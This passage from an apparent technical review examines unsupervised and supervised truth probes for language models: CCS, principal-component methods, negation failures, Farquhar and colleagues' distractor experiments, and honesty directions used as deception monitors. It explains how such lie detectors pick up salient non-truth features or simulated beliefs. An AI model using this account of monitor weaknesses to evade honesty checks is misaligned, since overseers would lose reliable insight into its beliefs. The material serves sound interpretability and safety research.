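| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 78.8 |
| Mean of these five | 71.2 | 70.1 |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 77.6 | 65.3 |

Emmons, using slightly lower averages than those in the table, calculated that the principal component reached 97 percent of CCS's accuracy and that a related method that looks for two clusters reached 98 percent. The table's figures give about 98.5 percent for the principal component. These ratios make the methods look closer than they are, because random guessing already scores 50. Counting only the points above 50, the principal component scored 20.1 to CCS's 21.2, or 95 percent as much. On T0, however, the principal component scored 12 points lower than CCS, while the clustering method scored slightly higher.

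Emmons suspected that even the small remaining gap might not come from the loss. CCS could adjust the constant in its probe, while the other two methods always divided the scores at zero. He suggested comparing AUROC instead, which would remove that difference.

The similar results have a mathematical explanation, which Emmons credited to Belrose. Let $u$ and $v$ be the scores that a direction gives to the "Yes" and "No" halves of a pair. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

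$$\mathrm{Var}(u - v) = E[u^2] + E[v^2] - 2E[uv].$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when $u$ and $v$ have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. A pair scored 1 and −1 contributes 4, while a pair scored 1 and 1 contributes 0. Principal component analysis on the differences therefore favours much the same directions as the CCS loss.

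The special loss adds little, but the comparison doesn't show that consistency is irrelevant, because subtracting one half of each contrast pair from the other already builds it in. Schouten and Bloem's later result is compatible with this, since their exact solution performed about as well as the original search. If the pairs matter most, their weaknesses should also affect any method that relies on them. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that an uneven mix of correct answers harms other methods based on contrast pairs too.

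### Statements with "not" in them

Both re-analyses kept the kind of pair CCS uses, a statement and its opposite. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann posted *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* at the end of June 2023. Instead of a question with two answers, they used a plain sentence and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They tested both CCS and probes trained on labelled data, using LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta.

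The labelled probes followed a design that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had proposed earlier that year, a small neural network with several layers, trained on simple statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on all subjects but one and tested it on the one left out, to check that it had learned more than the facts of a single field. Levinstein and Herrmann got good results from the same test. They then tried the probes on negated versions of the scientific facts and of the statements about companies, roughly half of which were true.

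| Test statements | Negated statements in training | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | None | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | None | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts | Companies | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | None | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies | None | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies | Facts | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

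These are percentages of correct answers, and five of the six scores for probes trained without negated sentences are below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a probe might have learned a feature such as "true and contains no negation", but that probe would call every negated sentence false and score about 50 percent. A probe that scores 37 percent seems more likely to respond partly to whether "earth" and "orbit the sun" belong together, regardless of the "not" between them. If it ignored the "not" completely, it would score about 18 percent, so the "not" must have had some effect on its answers.

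Adding the plain versions of the test sentences and labelled negations from the other subject raised the scores to only between 53 and 63 percent. This is a serious failure, because the training data then included both the facts and examples of how negation works. The choice of layers may have contributed, however. Readers of *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper, objected that middle layers represent abstract properties better than late ones. One reported that the best probe on a later 80-layer model used layer 22. Roger's results with GPT-J also support this objection.

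CCS did no better, with accuracy between 50 and 57 percent even though its loss was close to zero. The lowest possible score is 50 percent. On the last layer, a non-linear probe gave the plain sentences an average probability of 0.968 and the negated ones 0.035. This probe had only learned to recognise negation, which normalisation was supposed to prevent.

The original paper presented this as the usual way CCS failed, but it applies only to non-linear probes. Normalisation gives both groups of sentences the same average, so a linear score also has the same average in both and cannot separate them cleanly. A non-linear probe can still use differences in how the groups spread around that average. In the journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann credit Daniel Filan with pointing this out. CCS still failed with linear probes, which also reached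 a loss of 0.002 to 0.004 but were right only 53 to 56 percent of the time, because they had found directions that obeyed the rule but were unrelated to truth.

The experiment changed both the model and the pairs, so it can't show which change caused the failure. GPT-J, the only model in the original study built like LLaMA, had already given weak results. Even so, the loss was nearly perfect while the answers were nearly random, which is strong evidence that a low loss does not identify truth.

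### Is there a belief to find?

Levinstein and Herrmann thought better experiments would not remove the problem for either labelled probes or CCS. A labelled probe learns to predict the labels, and people can label only statements whose truth they can settle. That excludes claims such as "We are morally responsible for our choices", or a disputed forecast about the minimum wage. Among the statements that remain, the true ones are nearly the same as the ones that are widely believed, easy to verify online or accepted by scientists, so a probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would pass the usual tests. More careful data can rule out some of these alternatives, but ruling out all of them would require confident labels for the statements that are hardest to label confidently.

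Mistakes in the labels favour a probe that tracks human opinion over one that tracks truth, just as they favour the human simulator in the ELK report. For example, one of Azaria and Mitchell's facts was that humans have five senses, which is a common belief but not clearly true.

Their argument against CCS starts from the fact that, for any property $P$, the probability that a sentence is true and has $P$ and the probability that it is false or lacks $P$ add up to 1. They conclude that coherence cannot distinguish truth from a property such as "true and commonly believed". This doesn't follow, because CCS applies one probe to both a sentence and its negation. When most people reject a true sentence, the sentence is not "true and commonly believed", and neither is its negation, which is false. A perfect probe for that property would therefore give both a probability near 0 and have a high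 loss. The argument succeeds for "believed by most people", a case that Burns had already acknowledged. It also succeeds wherever truth and common belief coincide, as they do in most test data.

Even an accurate probe might not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor who makes excellent forecasts of share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle but contradict what he believes. They adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use it, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition. CCS's outputs also cannot show how sure a model is, because its loss falls when a probe replaces 0.6 and 0.4 with 0.99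 and 0.01.

Some critics deny that there is any belief to find. Emily Bender and colleagues, and separately Murray Shanahan, had argued that a language model only predicts which words follow others, without regard to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that an investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs to make one. Keeping track of what is true could likewise help a model predict text, as Burns had also argued. They don't claim that models do this, and they note that accurate beliefs sometimes bring no advantage, so they consider the question largely empirical. Their reply seems right, though keeping track of what people believe could help a model predict text for the same reason.

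One of their proposals would test uncertainty directly. A researcher could tell the model that an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, then probe the statement that a ball drawn at random is purple. The correct label is 0.4, regardless of what people believe.

### What was settled by autumn 2023

By autumn, it was fairly clear that the consistency loss was not the main source of CCS's accuracy, and that a low loss did not guarantee that CCS had found truth. Researchers were still trying to work out what the loss rewarded. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) examined this question at the start of November.

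It was much less clear what CCS had found when it worked. None of the re-analyses tested a probe on questions where a model had the right answer and people had the wrong one, the case that had made the method interesting. The failures on negation did not rule out labelled probes either, since they came from one model, three late layers and training data with few negated sentences. In October, Marks and Tegmark (2023) acknowledged in *The Geometry of Truth* that truth probes had become controversial, partly because they failed to generalise in basic ways, and responded with more carefully built sets of true and false statements. In December, Farquhar and colleagues examined the unsupervised methods, proving theorems about the CCS loss and running experiments with distracting features planted in the data.

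## Why can the method find something other than truth?

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, were initially optimistic about CCS. In a forum post about their paper, they explain that they had hoped to build a deception detector by comparing what CCS found in a model's activations with the model's output. They spent a long time on this without success and concluded that CCS finds whichever feature is most salient, meaning the one that accounts for most of the variation in the activations.

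### Any set of answers can have a perfect loss

The paper's Theorem 1 covers any yes-or-no feature of a question, including features that have nothing to do with the answer. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem states that a probe with the outputs $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$ has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, and that its prediction for "Yes" is $h(q)$ itself. To prove it, put the two outputs into the formulas for the loss and the prediction:

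$$L = \big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0 + 0$$

$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[h + (1 - (1 - h))\big] = h$$

The second term of the loss is zero because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is always 0.

Suppose the feature is that the question begins with "Are". The probe then answers "Yes" to "Are cats reptiles?" and "No" to "Is Paris in France?", and its loss is perfect. This is possible because the loss looks at one contrast pair at a time, so no term in it connects the answer to one question with the answer to another. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to answer a thousand yes-or-no questions, and every one of them can have zero loss. (A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only come very close.)

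Theorem 2 extends the result to imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss. Farquhar and colleagues construct it by keeping the first probe's outputs wherever its answer already matches the chosen one and replacing each output $p$ with $1 - p$ everywhere else. For instance, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which turns a "Yes" into a "No".

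The consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases. But the original confidence loss drops from 0.04 to 0.01, because it only rewards outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and replaced the term with a symmetric one, which they also used in their experiments:

$$\min\{p(x^+),\; p(x^-),\; 1 - p(x^+),\; 1 - p(x^-)\}^2$$

With this version, both probes have a total loss of 0.02. The correction makes the proof tidier, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because swapping the two outputs, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.2 and 0.9, also reverses the answer and leaves even the original loss unchanged.

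Theorem 2 shows that truth need not have a lower CCS loss than its rivals. But both theorems are about outputs, and they don't show that a linear probe could produce those outputs from a model's activations, or that training would find such a probe. The first limit matters little on a small dataset, because a linear probe can usually fit almost any division of the texts when there are fewer texts than numbers in each activation vector. It matters much more on new questions, because the probe then needs a direction that encodes the feature.

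The theorems therefore leave open Burns's original guess that few features inside a language model obey the rule of negation, but they show that a low loss alone does not establish that CCS has found knowledge. What CCS finds must also depend on its inductive biases, which are the tendencies of the model, the prompt, the probe and the training procedure to favour some solutions over others. Farquhar and colleagues think the burden of proof lies with the method's supporters, since nobody had given a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to find knowledge rather than many other things. That seems fair, given that Levinstein and Herrmann had already trained linear probes with near-zero loss and near-chance accuracy.

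### Bananas and sheds

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS would learn a feature other than truth in practice. They used three language models: T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also studied; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of it further trained to follow instructions; and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. They applied CCS, principal component analysis and k-means, a standard clustering method, to each model's activations. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, which gave CCS 50 different sets of starting weights, and reported every run, not only the one with the lowest loss.

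The first experiment used contrast pairs of film reviews ending in "positive" or "negative", as in the original CCS study. Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" to the end of the review text in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" in the other half. Both prompts in a pair received the same word.

On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods did well without the extra words. Adding the words reduced their accuracy on sentiment to chance. Principal component analysis and k-means instead sorted the reviews by whether the added word was "Banana" or "Shed". A substantial number of the 50 CCS probes separated the two words perfectly, while others did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

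The added words had less effect on probes trained on T5-FLAN-XXL, though some CCS probes still learned them. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, Chinchilla's activations varied more with the right answer than with the added word, so principal component analysis and k-means stayed accurate. CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word. These results would be expected if the methods follow whichever feature is more salient, but they also mean that the outcome depends on the dataset.

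The test was also unusually hard. Farquhar and colleagues took the activations at the last token, which in the altered texts was part of "Banana" or "Shed". They acknowledge that real data is unlikely to contain anything so obvious. They worry about patterns that nobody notices, such as some questions beginning with "What" and others with "Why". *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) later found the same weakness with more realistic distractions.

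### How can a probe for "Banana" have a low loss?

One reader of the forum post pointed out that the result looked impossible. Since both halves of a pair end in the same word, a probe that detected "Banana" would give both halves the same output. Its consistency loss would be 1 on every pair, worse than the 0.2 of Roger's constant probe. It also couldn't sort the reviews, because it would predict 0.5 for all of them.

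In the replies, Farquhar and colleagues explained that the probe had learned the exclusive-or of the added word and the label before it. This is 1 when either the text ends in "Banana" or the label is "negative", but not both.

| End of the text | Plain "Banana" probe | Exclusive-or probe |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 |

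The exclusive-or probe gives opposite outputs to the two halves of every pair, so its loss is zero. Its prediction, averaged over the two halves, is 1 for every "Banana" review and 0 for every "Shed" review. This is the probe from Theorem 1, with "ends in Banana" as the feature $h$.

The probe must still detect whether the label is "positive" or "negative", which normalisation is meant to remove. To see why normalisation fails, suppose each activation had three numbers, one for the label, one for the added word and one for their exclusive-or.

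| End of the text | Activation | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| negative. Banana | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| positive. Shed | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| negative. Shed | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |

The mean is (1, 0, 0) for the "positive" texts and (−1, 0, 0) for the "negative" ones. Subtracting each group's mean sets the first number to zero. The third number already averages zero in both groups, so the subtraction doesn't change it. It is now the only number that differs between the two halves of a pair, so it is the only one CCS can use. Principal component analysis finds it too, because the difference within a pair is (0, 0, 2) for "Banana" and (0, 0, −2) for "Shed".

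Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, derive the leftover term more generally. Let $d_B$ be the average difference between the "positive" and "negative" activations when the text ends in "Banana", and $d_S$ the same difference for "Shed". When the two words are equally common, normalisation subtracts the average of the two, which leaves

$$d_B - \tfrac{1}{2}(d_B + d_S) = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_B - d_S)$$

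for the "Banana" pairs and the opposite for the "Shed" pairs. The remainder is zero only if the label changes the activations in exactly the same way whichever word follows it. In a large network, where each layer mixes information from many words, that would be surprising.

A text that calls a review "negative" is true if the review is unfavourable, so its truth is the exclusive-or of "the review is favourable" and "the label is negative". CCS is supposed to find that combination, but the distracting word produces another combination of the same form. More normalisation could therefore remove the truth along with the distraction, although Laurito and colleagues later found a way to remove some distractions first.

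When both combinations are present, the search tends to find the larger one. Suppose the number for truth is 1 or −1 and the number for the distraction is 2 or −2. A probe with a weight of 1 on truth outputs 0.73 and 0.27, for a loss of about 0.07. The same weight on the distraction gives 0.88 and 0.12, for a loss of about 0.01. Larger weights would bring both losses close to zero, but training reduces the loss faster along the distracting direction. The random starting point can still affect which one the probe learns, which may be why different runs of CCS learned different features.

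### Do language models really compute the exclusive-or?

The explanation only works if the model has already computed the exclusive-or of the label and the added word. If the model represents only the label and the word, with one number for each, the four kinds of text lie at the corners of a square. The exclusive-or is the same at opposite corners, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, so a linear probe needs a third number that represents the exclusive-or.

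The reader who had raised the puzzle doubted that models have a feature for the exclusive-or. If they computed the exclusive-or of any two features $a$ and $b$ and gave it the same weight as $a$ and $b$, ordinary probes should fail badly. A probe trained to detect $a$ using only texts without $b$ would rely on both $a$ and the exclusive-or, because the two always agree in those texts. On texts that contain $b$, the exclusive-or reverses and cancels the signal from $a$, so the probe would do no better than chance. Probes usually transfer to new data better than that, so the reader said it would be "shocking" if models computed exclusive-ors in general.

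A co-author of the paper replied that the team had seen the pattern in activation charts that it left out of the paper. The exclusive-or of $a$ and $b$ would also be useful to a model, because later layers can read any yes-or-no function of the two features linearly from $a$, $b$ and their exclusive-or. When "No" follows a statement, for example, working out whether that answer is right requires an exclusive-or. The co-author expected $a$ itself to be more salient than the exclusive-or, so an ordinary probe would mostly rely on $a$ and transfer well. CCS is unusual because normalisation removes the more salient feature and leaves the exclusive-or. The co-author offered the broader claim about language models as speculation.

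The sceptical reader then tested the claim on Meta's Llama 2 13B, using statements about cities. Half contained "not", and each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:" at random. A model has no obvious reason to combine the name with the "not", yet linear probes detected the exclusive-or of the two almost perfectly, even after normalisation had removed the information about "not" itself. The reader conceded the point, and Laurito and colleagues cite the result as evidence for their derivation.

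A network can compute the exclusive-or of two features with little computation. Many networks are built from units that add up their inputs and replace a negative total with zero. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, a unit with the total $a + b - 1$ outputs 1 only when both features are present, and the exclusive-or is $a + b$ minus twice that output. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights lets a linear probe read "both present" for every pair of features, as long as only a few features are present at once. But when the sceptical reader shuffled the weights of Llama 2, the exclusive-or was no longer detectable, so random weights alone probably don't explain why it was detectable in the original model.

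### Alice's opinions

The second experiment replaced the random words with a person's opinion. The altered prompt introduced Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review it gave her opinion, which Farquhar and colleagues had chosen at random, and ended with "I think it is" followed by "positive" or "negative". On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the actual sentiment poorly at every layer tested. A single mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL showed a clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

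The probes may not have found Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues caution in a footnote that a much simpler feature would give the same result. The text contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's view and once as the final label, and the probe may only detect whether the two words match. This feature is another exclusive-or, with its values reversed, and does not represent anyone's beliefs. The prompt also states that everybody copies Alice, so a probe that responded to how natural the last word was would follow her too.

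Laurito and colleagues repeated these tests on Mistral-7B, a smaller model. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers. The last three rows come from a related test, in which the model judged answers to questions under three different instructions.

| Test | CCS | Principal component | Labelled logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | 53 | 51 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion added | 56 | 68 | 85 |
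| No special instructions | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| Instructions to read literally | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| The same, given to "Professor Smith" | 76 | 79 | 81 |

The random words drew the unsupervised methods away from truth, as they had on Chinchilla. Alice's opinion also reduced CCS's accuracy to near chance, but only a few of its probes had learned her view. The effect on other models was often clearer, though weaker than in the original experiment. Farquhar and colleagues seem right that an inserted opinion can make CCS fail, but CCS doesn't always learn that opinion.

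In the third experiment, the prompt gave three worked examples in which Alice chose between two possible topics for a text, but it never stated her opinion on the text in question. In the examples, she answered correctly except when the right answer was "company", which she avoided because she was an anti-capitalist. For instance, she classed a large drinks company as an album. Half of the test texts were about companies and the rest covered thirteen other topics. Farquhar and colleagues used only those other topics to decide which side of a probe meant "true", so that reversing the whole probe couldn't hide its mistakes about companies.

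With Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answer about companies while doing well on the other topics. This is more worrying than the banana result because no single word marks the feature, and a probe that is wrong only about companies would look reliable in many tests.

This result is also the least secure. Principal component analysis and k-means mostly gave the right answer. T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate, and with T5-11B the probes mainly learned to distinguish companies from everything else, whether or not Alice was an anti-capitalist. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in any of the three models they tried. The wording is also a problem, because each text ended by reporting which choice Alice made. After those examples, a text in which she gets a company wrong is arguably the accurate one, so a probe that followed Alice might have been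 tracking the truth about what she would say.

### Changing the instructions

The fourth experiment added no distraction. Farquhar and colleagues asked whether answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, were true or false. They compared a plain prompt with one that told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid popular myths, and with a third that described a Professor Smith who had been given the same instructions. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods were less accurate with the plain prompt than with the other two. The pattern was less regular on T5-FLAN-XXL, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance.

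They argue that a method that detected knowledge should not depend on such details. The replication on Mistral-7B, which used a different set of claims, helps to answer the objection that the instructions are relevant because they clarify the question and may lead the model to work out a better answer. Labelled logistic regression scored 81 percent with all three prompts, while CCS ranged from 66 to 76 percent. The information was therefore about equally available each time, and the prompt mainly changed whether a search without labels could find it.

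Without labels, researchers can't measure which prompt works best, so they have no principled way to choose one. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that researchers who try a few prompts, probes and training settings can easily convince themselves that they have found a model's knowledge.

### Agreement with a simpler method

In their last experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared the individual answers of CCS with those of principal component analysis, which Emmons had already shown to be nearly as accurate. If two methods are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68$ percent of the questions. In every case the researchers checked, the two methods agreed more often than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated.

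Farquhar and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that the consistency loss contributes little. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any two reasonable methods will tend to fail on the same hard questions. The failures with "Banana" and with Alice's stated opinion are stronger evidence, because principal component analysis made the same kind of mistake as CCS without using the CCS loss. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that future unsupervised methods could fail in similar ways even if they rest on quite different ideas.

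### The missing evidence about simulated beliefs

Farquhar and colleagues worried less about stray words than about the search finding someone else's beliefs instead of the model's own. A language model trained on human writing can benefit from representing what many people believe, including political groups, famous individuals and followers of superstitions. Each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own, so adding more rules of logic to the search would not exclude them.

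Burns had proposed using very hard questions, on which people would be unsure, to pick out the model's own knowledge. In their forum post, Farquhar and colleagues reply that a simulated character need not be human. A highly capable AI system might represent the beliefs of another such system, or imagine a copy of itself that is wrong only about the point in question, since imagining how the world would be if one were mistaken is a useful way to reason. Such characters could be confident on the hard questions too. This is a good answer to Burns's proposal, though it concerns systems far more capable than any that had been tested.

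They also looked for direct evidence and failed to find it. They built a dataset of claims that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and checked whether CCS would recover the beliefs of people who held that stance. It mostly produced inaccurate probes that did not agree with one another. They suggested that the idea might be wrong, that Chinchilla might be too weak to detect the pattern, or that the code might have contained a bug. They thought it likely that CCS had found no robust direction. They were also certain that the probes had transferred badly from the training data to the data used to interpret them, which may have caused the whole failure.

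Most of them still put the probability that the original idea was correct at about 90 to 95 percent, and one put it at 75 percent. All of these estimates were lower than before the experiment. They rest on the theoretical argument, since the experiment that should have supported it did not. Showing that CCS can learn a planted word is quite different from showing that it finds a simulated person's beliefs.

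Some readers questioned whether Chinchilla was a suitable model for these experiments. One argued that a system trained only to imitate human text has no knowledge of its own, so every belief in it belongs to a simulated human. Another disagreed and imagined a story in which a father secretly eats all the cookies before his children go to the kitchen for them. To continue the story well, a model has to represent that the cookies are gone, although every child believes otherwise. The simplest way to do this might be to represent reality once and treat each character's beliefs as small departures from it. If models work like that, they could represent truth differently from other beliefs, but none of the experiments tested this.

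### How far the authors went

The post reports its authors' probabilities, based on a poll of five of the six. They were more than 95 percent confident that CCS was unlikely to directly help implement any AI alignment strategy, and 70 percent confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. The lower confidence about the wider family is sensible, because the theorems apply only to the CCS loss and a future method could use stricter rules. The authors considered a full solution to ELK somewhere between extremely difficult and nearly impossible, as they had before CCS appeared, though most thought partial solutions were hard but possible.

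They named three results that would make them substantially more hopeful. The first was a demonstration, based on a model's inner workings, that it stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it simulates. The second was a loss function whose logic gives strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge. The third was an objective way to tell whether the features found by a search include that knowledge.

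They disagreed most directly with Burns and colleagues on this last point. In their view, the original experiments gave no evidence that CCS had found the model's own knowledge, because a simulated person's beliefs could match the human labels just as well on most of the data. The same doubt applies to a probe trained on those labels, but in an edit to the post they acknowledged that supervision is probably feasible in many less extreme cases and "seems like a good place to start".

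## What do supervised truth probes do differently?

Training with labels removes the weakness that the banana experiment exposed. When Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment, logistic regression trained with labels stayed accurate while CCS fell almost to chance. The difference comes from their losses. In the earlier example, truth set one number in the activation to 1 or −1, the added word set another to 2 or −2, and CCS tended to find the second number because it was larger. For a labelled probe, a weight of 1 on the number for truth lowers the average loss to 0.31, from 0.69 for a probe that always answers 0.5. The same weight on the number for the added word raises the loss to 1.13, because its sign matches the label only half the time and the probe is confidently wrong the other half.

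This protection doesn't extend to features that do agree with the labels. Suppose a yes-or-no feature matches the label on a share $a$ of the training examples, equally often for true and false ones. The lowest loss that a probe can reach by reading this feature alone is

$$L(a) = -a \log a - (1-a)\log(1-a).$$

That is 0.69 when $a$ is 0.5, 0.33 when it is 0.9, and 0.06 when it is 0.99. If the feature always matches, the loss can fall to zero and training cannot distinguish the feature from truth. Several features could match the labels this closely, such as whether most people believe a statement, whether its words usually go together, or whether the model is about to say it. Much of the research on truth probes in 2023 and 2024 therefore depended on finding training and test data in which one of these features would label some statements differently than truth does.

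### Testing on a new topic

A probe trained on labelled data might only learn facts about one subject. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, guarded against this by always testing their classifier on a topic it had not seen. They posted the first version in April 2023, less than five months after the CCS paper.

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they wrote a true sentence from one row of a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made a false one by substituting the value from another row. Their classifier, SAPLMA, was a small neural network with three hidden layers that took as input 4,096 numbers from one layer of the language model.

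Averaged over the topics, the classifier's accuracy at the best of the five layers tested was 71 percent with Facebook's OPT-6.7b and 83 percent with LLaMA2-7b. When prompted with a few worked examples, OPT labelled only about 54 percent of the sentences correctly. The gap is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because OPT was poor at answering such questions in any form. Shuffling the labels was a better check. The classifier could then fit only 62.5 percent of its training sentences, compared with 86.4 percent for the real labels, so it had not simply memorised the real labels.

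The classifier did worse on 245 sentences written by OPT. It ranked them fairly well, with an AUROC of up to 0.76, but its accuracy was at most 64 percent. It classified about 70 percent of the sentences as true, when fewer than half were. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased the best accuracy to 71 percent, but choosing that threshold required labels for some of the new sentences.

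Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the classifier might classify any plausible sentence as true. In one example that supports this, it gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a probability of 0.99 but "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for the same thing, only 0.05. But it gave the common phrase "The Earth is flat" only 0.03, so it wasn't merely measuring how common a phrase is.

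Despite the paper's title, none of these sentences were lies in the ordinary sense. Azaria and Mitchell wanted to detect errors, and they explain why a model might represent its own sentence as false just after writing it. A model chooses one token at a time, and once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings are left. GPT-4 completed the sentence with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong.

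### Misconceptions and instructions

Azaria and Mitchell's test included false statements that hardly anyone believes, such as that hydrogen's atomic number is 34, so a probe for common belief could have passed it. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, June 2023) instead used TruthfulQA, which consists largely of questions that many people get wrong. Its 817 questions yielded 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false.

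Li and colleagues probed LLaMA-7B one attention head at a time. Each layer has many attention heads, which are small units that bring information from other tokens into the current one. Probes on most heads had accuracy near chance, but a probe on the 18th head of the 14th layer classified 83.3 percent of the held-out answers correctly. Labeling every answer false would have scored about 56 percent. They split the data at random by answer, not by question, so for most held-out answers the training set included other answers to the same question.

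"Inference-Time Intervention" reports a gap of 40 percentage points between the accuracy of the probe and that of the model's own answers, and attributes it to knowledge that the model fails to express. The gap probably overstates how much the model knows but fails to express. The probe only had to classify finished answers as true or false, which guessing would get right half the time, whereas the model had to produce a true answer itself. TruthfulQA also counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a probe could gain some accuracy by classifying evasive answers as true.

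Li and colleagues then added a chosen direction to the activations of selected heads while the model wrote, to try to make its answers more truthful. Without this change, LLaMA-7B scored 30.5 percent on a measure that combines truthfulness and informativeness. Adding a random direction raised the score to 31.2, the CCS direction to 33.4, and the direction of the probe's weights to 34.8. The direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones raised it to 42.3. The direction that best separated the answers therefore changed the model's behaviour less than the difference between the averages did, a puzzle that Marks and Tegmark investigated.

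In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) labelled activations by the instruction the model had received. They gave the model each factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be untruthful. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the statements were true ones from Azaria and Mitchell's collection, and the comparison left out the last five tokens of each. Zou and colleagues took the difference between each pair of activations and used principal component analysis to find the main direction among the differences. The resulting "honesty" direction gives a score at every token, so it can be used to monitor a response as the model writes it.

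This method is partly supervised. Principal component analysis uses no labels, but the researcher knows which instruction came before each half of a pair. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that a labelled linear probe can be used instead of principal component analysis. Both halves contain the same statement, so its topic, its truth and most of the wording cancel out. The effect of the instruction remains, and the data cannot show whether the direction reflects honesty or only the instruction to be honest. Much of the later research on deception detectors nevertheless used the same contrast.

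### The difference between two averages

Also in October 2023, Marks and Tegmark built datasets in which little varied except truth. One used the template "The city of [city] is in [country]". For the false statements, they picked each country in proportion to how often it appeared in the true ones, so that sentences ending in "China" would not be mostly true. Other datasets covered Spanish translations and number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

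The datasets also included negated statements, which help separate truth from plausibility. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Truth and the probability of the text correlated at 0.85 for the plain city statements but at −0.63 for the negated ones. A probe that measured plausibility would do well on the plain statements and badly on the negated ones.

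To find where LLaMA-2-13B stores the information it uses to judge a statement, Marks and Tegmark asked it whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true. They replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", and measured how far each replacement moved the answer towards "TRUE". Replacing activations at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it had a large effect, so they placed their probes at the full stop.

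Because the statements varied in little besides their truth, principal component analysis separated true from false ones in the two larger models without labels. CCS also worked about as well as labelled probes when its contrast pairs were statements and their negations. Both results fit Farquhar and colleagues' conclusion that unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most salient. Here the researchers had made truth the most salient feature by choosing the data carefully, which can partly substitute for labels.

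Their own probe, the mass-mean probe, needs no iterative training. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements, $\mu^-$, from the average of the true ones, $\mu^+$:

$$\theta_{\text{mm}} = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta_{\text{mm}} \cdot x)$$

Logistic regression can find a direction other than the truth direction even when truth is represented linearly and the labels are perfect. Suppose truth moves an activation along (1, 0), while another feature, such as whether a city is large, moves it along (1, 1).

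| Statement | Activation | Mass-mean score | Logistic regression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, large city | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 | 1 |
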